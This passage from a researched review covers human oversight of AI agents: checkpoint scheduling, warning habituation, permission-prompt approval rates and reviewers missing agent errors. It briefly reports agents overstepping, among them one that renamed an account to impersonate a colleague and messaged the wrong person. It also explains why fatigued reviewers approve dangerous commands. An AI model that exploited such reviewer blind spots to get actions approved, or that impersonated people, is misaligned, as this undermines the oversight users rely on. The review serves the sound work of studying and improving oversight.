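| All | | | 264.70 s | 228.86 s | 13.54% |

The model used these success rates to choose checkpoints. People spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation was 38% shorter because there were fewer steps to think about. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred the end check. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work.

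The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but late errors made the checkpoint schedule 4.5% slower. Suppose a 12-step task takes ten seconds per step and has checkpoints after steps 4, 8 and 12. If step 2 goes wrong, the agent redoes three steps instead of eleven, which saves 80 seconds. If step 11 goes wrong, the agent redoes two steps under either schedule. The user has fewer steps to inspect, but in the experiment this did not make up for the extra confirmations.

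The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because all six paired trials contained an error. Each participant also did one unpaired trial without an error. At the success rates in the table, about a third of tasks would go right the first time, and checkpoints can only slow those down. If checkpoints slowed those tasks by 4.5%, as they did tasks with late errors, the average saving would be roughly 8%. The same bias may have affected participants' preferences, since they had just watched an agent fail in six of seven trials.

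The experiment also compared the model's schedule with only one alternative. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues placed varying numbers of checkpoints at random and ran each version 5,000 times. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. When all the steps are about equally reliable, the number of checkpoints seems to matter more than their exact positions.

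### How real mistakes differ from the model's

In the model, every state after a mistake is wrong until the user intervenes, but real agents often repair their own mistakes. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, of which the agents later repaired 205. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A checkpoint saves less than the model predicts if the agent would soon have fixed the mistake itself. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, so waiting a few steps before asking the user may do little harm.

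The model also assumes that users will recognise a wrong state when they see one. In five of the 40 trials in the first study, people failed to identify an error. Some of these errors were matters of taste, such as an agent choosing a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Other errors are invisible at first. In the failed coding runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. One agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, failed without getting an error message, and built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, so someone who checked at step 10 would have seen web pages appearing and probably approved them.

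Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Even when users know that something is wrong, there may be no single first mistake to find. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents hundreds of times from different points in 47 failed runs and measured how often they went on to succeed. In 30 of the runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss. A software engineer also marked the first mistake in some of these runs. The researchers tested ten of the marked steps and found that the chance of success had not dropped at five of them.

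Early errors are the most valuable to catch, but they may also be the hardest to trace. *TrajAudit* (2026), an automated diagnosis tool, located 19–26% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54–57% of those near the middle. When it identified the wrong step, that step usually came after the actual error. A user who made the same mistake would have the agent redo the later steps without fixing the original error.

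However, the model pessimistically assumes that a step is just as likely to fail again after the user explains what went wrong. If corrections always worked, the two-step costs would be $9-8p$ for checking at the end and $8-6p$ for checking each step. They would be equal at 50% instead of 62%, so fewer agents would need the extra check. The truth is probably in between, since a good explanation helps but doesn't guarantee success. When Qi and colleagues turned their tool's diagnoses into advice and had agents retry the same tasks, success improved by 10.8% on average.

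The best positions for checkpoints depend on where mistakes tend to occur. Decisive errors came about a quarter of the way through the failed coding runs, which favours early checkpoints. Qi and colleagues found them in the middle or later in customer-service tasks and longer coding tasks, where agents spend many steps gathering information before deciding anything. The model can account for these differences because each step has its own success rate. In one simulation, four unreliable steps in the middle of a 16-step task received more checkpoints than the steps around them. If nobody knows where the weak steps are, even spacing is a reasonable default. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) shows that even spacing minimises the worst-case error in locating a fault when all steps are alike. In its 20-step test, checkpoints after steps 5, 10 and 15 cut that error by 40–47% compared with early, late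 or random placement.

### More reliable agents and the square-root rule

The best number of checkpoints falls as agents become more reliable. Zhou and colleagues varied the per-step success rate in a 16-step image-editing task. At 70% or below, the model placed a checkpoint after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checkpoints dropped rapidly, and at 99% only the final one remained. An agent with a 99% success rate per step would still fail about 15% of such tasks.

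Some current models are already in that range for some kinds of work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 maths problems in which each answer fed into the next. Working through each chain in one go, the model got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains, equivalent to about 99.4% per problem. The 87.5–93% in the checkpoint experiment came from earlier agents doing different work, so its 13.54% saving is weak evidence of what checkpoints would save with a model like this.

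Longer tasks pull the other way, since even a reliable agent will slip somewhere in a thousand steps. A simple rule shows how the two effects balance. Suppose a check costs as much as $c$ steps of work, each step fails with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and a failed check means redoing everything since the last one. With a check every $k$ steps, checking adds about $c/k$ to the cost of each step. A stretch of $k$ steps fails with probability of about $k\varepsilon$ and takes $k$ steps to redo, which adds about $k\varepsilon$ per step. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

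$$k\approx\sqrt{\frac{c}{\varepsilon}}.$$

If a check takes as long as four steps, the best interval between checks is about 20 steps at 99% reliability, 63 at 99.9% and 200 at 99.99%. Reducing the agent's failure rate 100-fold therefore reduces the number of checks only tenfold.

J. W. Young derived a square-root rule of this kind for how often a computer should save its work during a long calculation. Zhao, Guo and colleagues worked out an exact version for agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, about 4.9% of which went wrong. When they counted a check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps, the formula correctly predicted that the most efficient of the intervals they tried would be every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively. The checker was a program that never made a mistake, so the test supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that the formula works with human reviewers.

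Under this rule, the best interval also depends heavily on what the user is doing. In the experiment, people waited for the agent and had no other work to resume. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of image editing, a confirmation took ten seconds. Someone who spends 20 seconds reviewing and another minute getting back to other work loses eight times as much time, which makes the best interval nearly three times as long. The model also treats a second of the agent's time as worth the same as a second of the user's. If the agent's time is worth only a tenth as much, as in the $47 example, the interval grows by another factor of three.

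### What reliability engineers do differently

Zhou and colleagues took the idea of scheduling checks from reliability engineering, where people have long had to decide how often to inspect railways and factory machines. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019), a typical example, balances the cost of inspections, replacement parts and downtime, and recalculates the next interval after each inspection from the age of every component. Zhou and colleagues' model can likewise recalculate when an agent changes its plan. But machines wear out, so their risk of failure depends on age, whereas an agent's next step may be risky simply because it involves an unfamiliar website.

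Another common approach, the delay-time model, dates from Christer's 1982 work. In this model, a defect appears some time before it causes a breakdown, and an inspection during that delay can prevent the breakdown. Coding agents do not fit this pattern well. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' failed runs, by about step 12 half the agents had passed the point after which they never recovered, four steps before the typical first visible sign of trouble. A person might still have rescued the work after that point, but an inspection during the delay could easily have found nothing.

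Engineers have also dropped some assumptions that Zhou and colleagues keep. Zhou and colleagues assume that an agent's corrected step has the same chance of failing as before, which maintenance engineers would call "as bad as old". *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) allows a repair to leave a machine somewhere between that state and "as good as new". Zhou and colleagues also assume that users' checks catch every error, whereas *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) allows an inspection to miss a fault, as an early cancer test might.

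### Redoing work and steps that cannot be undone

The model assumes that an agent can return to an earlier step and that redoing each later step takes a known amount of time. Software can save copies of the files in a project folder and restore one after a mistake. But the amount of work a copy protects poorly predicts how much time it saves. *RippleCP* (2026) measured this for coding agents. The first copy saved 100.0 seconds per task, while a second copy, made one step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work but saved no time.

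Restoring an earlier state may also leave the cause of the mistake in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse the logs of 95 failed runs. Claude judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the agent would have repeated the mistake because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule. Nobody reran the agents to check, but these judgements suggest why a user's correction matters more than the saved state.

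An agent cannot reverse some effects of its actions. In a simulated company, one agent had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", then sent its question to someone else. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back or unsent the message.

Irreversible steps can change which option costs less in the two-step calculation. Suppose step 1 writes an invoice and step 2 emails it, and each wrong invoice that reaches the customer costs an extra $h$ units. Checking only at the end lets through an average of $(1-p)/p$ wrong invoices per task, or one for every nine tasks at 90% reliability. This raises the expected cost from 1.88 to $1.88+h/9$, while checking each step still costs 2.67. The extra check is therefore worthwhile once $h$ exceeds about seven units, and a wrong invoice sent to a customer could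 easily cost that much.

A check after step 2 would not help if the agent sent the right invoice to the wrong address. Preventing that mistake requires a permission prompt before the email goes out, but the model only schedules checks on completed work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a checkpoint before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends concentrating attention just before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse. It takes a separate calculation to decide how risky a single action must be to justify a permission prompt.

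### When the reviewer misses the error

In Zhou and colleagues' model, once a user confirms a state, every earlier step counts as correct. If the user has missed an error, later diagnosis starts in the wrong place and may never find it, and the time calculation still counts the task as finished correctly. Suppose each step is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of errors without ever rejecting good work. Of every 100 attempts at a step, the reviewer accepts 90 good ones and two bad ones, so about 2.2% of accepted steps are wrong. After ten accepted steps, the chance that at least one error has got through is about 20%.

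Missed errors are a reason to check more often if later checks can still catch them. With a catch rate of 50%, catching an error takes two checks on average, so the agent has to redo about two intervals of work instead of one. The best interval then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 20 steps to 14 in the earlier example.

This holds only if the reviewer stays equally attentive. Suppose doubling the number of checks gives the reviewer two chances to catch each error but halves the catch rate per check from 80% to 40%. The chance of catching an error is then $1-0.6^2=64\%$, so the reviewer does twice as many checks and catches fewer errors.

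## What research on phone, browser and hospital warnings found

The halved catch rate in the last example was an assumption. Researchers were measuring how people respond to repeated warnings from phones, browsers and hospital software long before AI agents needed supervision. Much of the current thinking about permission prompts comes from this work.

### Who reads and understands Android permissions

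In 2011, an Android phone showed a list of permissions before it installed an app, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people read and understood these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop, watching each person install apps on their own phone. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention their interest in security, so that nobody would be unusually careful.

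Four of 24 people (17%) looked at the permissions while installing a coupon app. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked the last time they installed something. Ten of the 24 had never noticed the permissions list. The other ten knew about it but didn't look, and three of them said they used to read it but had stopped. One woman had once worried about apps requesting her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

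Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow. On average they got 21% right, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, although 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Poor labels probably caused some of the mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

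Respondents who said they had looked at permissions did somewhat better, but got only 30.3% right. Multiplying that by the 17.5% who looked suggests that about 5% of people both looked at the list and would have fully understood a given item on it. At that rate, even if everyone had read the list, they would not have fully understood most of the items.

The minority who paid attention may still have helped other users. A fifth of the people interviewed could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could warn others through app reviews, which 22 of the 25 interviewees read. This could work for an app that thousands of people install, but it is little help with a command that an agent has just written for one user.

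### 25 million browser warnings

Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignore most browser warnings, but the laboratory setting may have made them more likely to do so. In one study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data that Chrome and Firefox collected during normal browsing. They analysed 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, and measured how often people clicked through to the site.

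| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The low figures show that people will heed a warning that interrupts something they want to do. Malware and phishing warnings were also almost always right. SSL warnings were much less reliable, because a badly configured site triggers the same message as an attack. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using SSL set off a false warning. Many of the people counted in Chrome's 70.2% were therefore in no danger, and Akhawe and Felt could not tell which ones, so the figure does not measure how often people ignored a real attack.

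Part of the gap between the browsers came from how often each one showed warnings. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through out of two warnings (50%), and Chrome nine out of ten (90%), although the person made the same choices. Chrome also blocked some important sites with SSL errors, with no option to proceed, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. This could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The approval rate for an agent's prompts could likewise depend on whether the product remembers earlier answers.

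People also showed signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome, an unrecognised certificate issuer, accounted for 56% of the warnings. People clicked through 81.8% of these, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% of warnings, and people clicked through 57.4% of them, taking about a second longer. Frequency may not fully explain the difference, since an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, which makes the warning a surprise.

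Requiring more clicks did not seem to make people less likely to bypass browser warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. Users also rarely looked for more information. Chrome users opened the explanation for only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

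### Dialogs that look like other dialogs

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a single consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, whereas Akhawe and Felt compared different warnings as they occurred. People were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, presumably because they had clicked past so many of those. They consented less often when the wording was polite or the buttons made it clear that the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell used response time and visits to the help page to separate considered answers from automatic ones.

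Even a small cue can lead people to give consent they don't remember well. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) tested cookie requests on 150 university students in two countries. Those who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted their choices more often.

The licence-agreement explanation implies that harmless dialogs can train people to ignore a dangerous one. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having 600 people sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations. After each picture, a small notification reported their score and they had to click "continue". A fake but realistic browser warning replaced the notification after the first picture for some people and after the fifteenth for others, who had by then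 dismissed 14 notifications.

The people who had dismissed 14 notifications paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to choose the safe option, even though they had never seen that warning before. The effect was larger when the warning looked more like the notifications. The researchers also showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and their reactions indicated that general tiredness was not the cause. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports three further experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging. Inattention again spread from notifications to warnings, but it spread less when the warnings looked different or required a different response.

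If an agent uses the same kind of box to ask permission to run tests and to delete a database, users are therefore likely to consider the database request less carefully. A measurement that counts only the dangerous prompts, which may be very rare, would miss this problem.

### Habituation in the brain and over three weeks

Most early studies inferred habituation from people ignoring warnings, but those people could also have been busy or not understood the warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation more directly, using functional MRI to track activity in different regions of the brain in 15 people on five consecutive days while recording their eye movements.

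Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with ordinary software screens. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed between showings, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. People had to rate how serious each warning was, so they had a reason to keep looking.

Activity in the brain's visual-processing areas fell as people saw warnings repeatedly within a session. On average, people's eyes came to rest on 9.1 places on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

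Looking less at a warning does no harm if a glance is enough to understand it, so the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used a specially built app store for three weeks. Every weekday the students had to install and rank three apps. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and about a third included a forbidden request.

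| | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looks the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning changes its appearance | 87% | 76% |

When the design stayed the same, the miss rate rose from 13% to 45%. Changing the design prevented about two-thirds of that increase. The students knew the rules and could simply pick another app, so neither ignorance nor what they stood to lose by refusing is a good explanation for the misses.

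Habituation may not explain the whole drop. Students who installed a forbidden app suffered no harm, and some may have concluded that the rules did not matter. But this was equally true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point difference between them at the end. The experiment also doesn't show whether changing the design would still work after three months, when students might have grown used to the changes.

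An online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Vance and colleagues, varied how often people saw a dialog before its content changed. Showing it more often cut the proportion who immediately noticed the change by a factor of three.

### Asking at the moment of use, or more quietly

Phone makers later moved many permission requests from installation to the first time an app needs the permission. This makes the request easier to understand, because someone looking up directions can see why a map app needs their location. But the phone then applies that one answer to later requests, when the reason may be different. For example, the app might read the location again at night while the phone is in a drawer.

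In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied permission decisions by 131 people using their phones in daily life. They then built a model that detects changes in context and predicts the user's decision from past choices and behaviour. The system prompts the user only when the model's confidence is low, and otherwise allows or denies the request automatically. *Predicting Smartphone Users’ Permission Decisions*, a summary from LERSSE, a laboratory involved in the work, reports that the model predicted decisions correctly 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as the existing system, which asks only on first use. That implies an error rate of roughly 13% for the existing system.

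Here an "error" means that the model's decision differs from the one the person would have made. This is a reasonable standard for privacy because people differ in what they want to share. It is a weaker standard for safety because if someone would have approved a harmful request without reading it, a model that predicts them perfectly will approve it too. The same problem arises when a model predicts a user's decisions about an agent's actions.

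Chrome's developers tried to make permission requests less disruptive while leaving the decision to the user. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues found in *Shhh...be quiet!* (2021) that 74% of Chrome's permission prompts came from websites that wanted to send notifications. Users granted only 12% of these notification requests on desktop computers and 23% on Android. Chrome therefore introduced a less intrusive prompt for sites whose requests people rarely granted, and for users who had just denied three requests in a row within 28 days. Users could also choose it in the settings.

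*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chrome's quiet prompt reduced the average denial rate by 30% and the grant rate by only 5%, so it mostly spared users the work of denying requests. To better decide when Chrome should use the quiet prompt, Harbach and colleagues added a machine-learning model that runs on the user's device. They also surveyed people's attitudes in a study with 13,100 participants.

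A website usually works even if the user never answers its request to send notifications. An agent that needs permission to install a package may be unable to continue without it, so a quieter prompt could leave the agent waiting longer unless it can treat silence as a refusal and find other work.

### Hospital alerts and justified overrides

In many hospitals, software checks each prescription and alerts the doctor to possible problems, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, which resemble the browser results. Hospital researchers went further than browser researchers by having pharmacists or doctors examine patients' records to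 judge whether overrides had been appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Two of the reviewed studies show how little the override rate reveals. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) examined 4,120 alerts about drugs and poor kidney function.

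| | Drug-interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 60% | 78.2% |
| Reviewed overrides judged appropriate | 68.2% | 29.4% |
| Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts | about 19% | about 55% |

The last row is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate. If every alert that doctors accepted was justified, they overrode about 32% of the justified interaction alerts and 72% of the justified kidney alerts. These are rough estimates, partly because the reviewers of interaction alerts sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Still, the doctors' judgment differed much more between the two types of alert than the 18-point difference in override rates suggests.

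Doctors can be right to override more than 90% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden the other 92.7%. In such a case, the problem is mainly that the software raises too many alerts. Likewise, a perfect reviewer would approve 28 of the website agent's 30 requests (93%), so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading.

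Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. The kidney study also found a possible sign of fatigue. Prescribers who had received 20 or fewer alerts overrode 70% of them on average, compared with 90.5% for those who had received more. However, the second group may have had different patients, so the number of alerts may not explain the difference.

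### Applying this research to agents

Habituation will almost certainly affect agent prompts, since it has appeared with very different messages and tasks. Showing a different command in each prompt may not protect users much. In the three-week app-store experiment, the requested permissions also changed from one warning to the next, but the catch rate still fell to 55% when the surrounding box stayed the same. Those students met a forbidden request in about every third warning. Someone supervising a coding agent may approve hundreds of harmless actions before meeting a dangerous one, so they have much less reason to keep looking.

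The size of the effect is harder to apply to agents, because an agent's request is part of a job the user assigned. A person who sees a malware warning can usually go to another website, and the students had ten apps to choose from each day, but refusing an agent's request may leave the job unfinished. Users therefore have a stronger motive to approve, and also better reason to, since they probably want most of the steps. Hospital alerts resemble agent prompts in that they interrupt work the doctor has chosen to do. However, the doctor has already thought about the prescription, while someone reviewing an agent's command may be considering it for the first time.

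Agent prompts can also be much harder to understand. The version of Android that Felt and colleagues describe had 134 permissions, so designers could in principle test and improve every description. An agent can propose a command that nobody has written before, and judging it may require knowing what is on the computer as well as what the command does. Someone who can't program may read such a prompt carefully and still not know whether to approve it.

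Technical knowledge would help people understand warnings but may not make them more careful. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux offers no special protection against a fake login page. The researchers knew which system people used but not how skilled they were. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that programmers will review an agent's requests more cautiously than other people.

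## How well people review the actions of AI agents

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, its figure was 97%, which the company took as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Many probably do, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, as with hospital alerts. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

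### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Let $q$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate and $b$ the wrongful block rate. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - qc - (1-q)b.$$

With $q$ at one in 1,000, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Almost everything else depends on how often people turn down harmless actions. Here are four imaginary reviewers:

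| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful block rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Catches every danger but is fussy | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |

The fussy reviewer stops every dangerous action and the random reviewer stops almost none, yet they approve equally often. At least 29 of every 30 refusals would be for harmless actions, which people may refuse because they dislike the agent's approach. The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% between March and August could therefore mean that users had become less careful, or that the agent was proposing fewer actions they didn't want.

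A 97% approval rate would be strong evidence of poor review if dangerous prompts were common. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, reviewers who refused only 3% of all prompts would stop at most 30% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic hasn't published the actual share, but it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Measuring the catch rate takes either expert judgements of real actions, as with the hospital alerts, or planted dangerous ones.

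### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The 1,053 people in Anthropic's experiment were professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. A dangerous command appeared partway through each session, but approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

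With that many people, chance could shift the result by only about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like approval fatigue, but declining attention during the session can account for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If everyone had kept up the early rate, 874 testers would still have approved the command. Some testers may have arrived already in the habit of approving, since habituation can carry over from similar dialogs.

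The decline is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position.

The testers also weren't working on their own projects. They would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, which probably made them less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, they were still more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. Outsiders also can't see the commands, so they can't judge how obvious the danger was.

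Anthropic was using the result to argue for making its own automated reviewer the default. In March, it had written that switching to that reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how a large group of testers behaved, not what a careful person can achieve.

### Comprehension, expectation and motivation

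People can miss a dangerous command even at the first prompt because they don't understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, and included an option to skip future prompts for the editing command.

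People can approve many unsafe requests even when such requests are common. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, half of all requests were unsafe, and people who saw the plainest prompt approved 55% of the unsafe ones.

People probably also catch more overreach when they expect it. In Yan's experiment, the 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and refused only about 6% of the actions their task required. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers might see dozens of ordinary prompts before the one that mattered. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two groups comes from expectation.

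Participants' opinions of each action also mattered. Only 21% of those 34 people let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, whereas 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The call counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people may have thought it was a good idea. Excluding the call raises the catch rate from 60% to 68%.

How well people review also depends on their motivation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

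Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code were an exception, saying they less often approved destructive commands and access to sensitive data without close review. A developer can check the code carefully and still miss that the agent sent a password somewhere while writing it, because that leaves no trace in the code.

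Developers who knew about the risks tended to review less carefully. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This could be because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

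In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people review an agent's actions depends on the importance of the task, their trust in the agent, time pressure and the possible consequences. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it fails when a dangerous action comes up in the middle of a task that seemed unimportant. The survey can't show how often reviewers catch bad actions, because it relies on self-reports and some actions don't need close review.

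### Checking without finding the error

Many people check an agent's work and still miss its errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

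| What people did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| More than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in total (39%). The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant to the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A reviewer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance wasn't zero.

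People rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

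A visible mistake by the agent may have made people more alert, but only briefly. When the hidden defect came straight after a task where the agent's code failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one successful task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. If the effect is real, people supervising an agent that rarely goes wrong would probably be less alert most of the time.

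These participants reviewed finished code in a setting that made checking easy, whereas someone facing a permission prompt usually can't run the command first to see what it does. But a command that deletes a database may be easier to recognise than a subtle arithmetic mistake. One participant also said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort, a problem that affects Anthropic's experiment too.

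*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also found misplaced confidence. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the actual one, and only three of those participants noticed.

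The final study compared the original display with the one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each person judged four answers with each display, two of which were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the original display to 77% (37 of 48) with the other. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven.

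The new display showed a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong. The ticks may have reassured people. An apparently sensible approach may have had the same effect, since participants in the second study who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. The studies had so few participants that the size of any of these effects is very uncertain, but they provide no evidence that a more convenient summary improves the catch rate.

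### 290 reports of misused files

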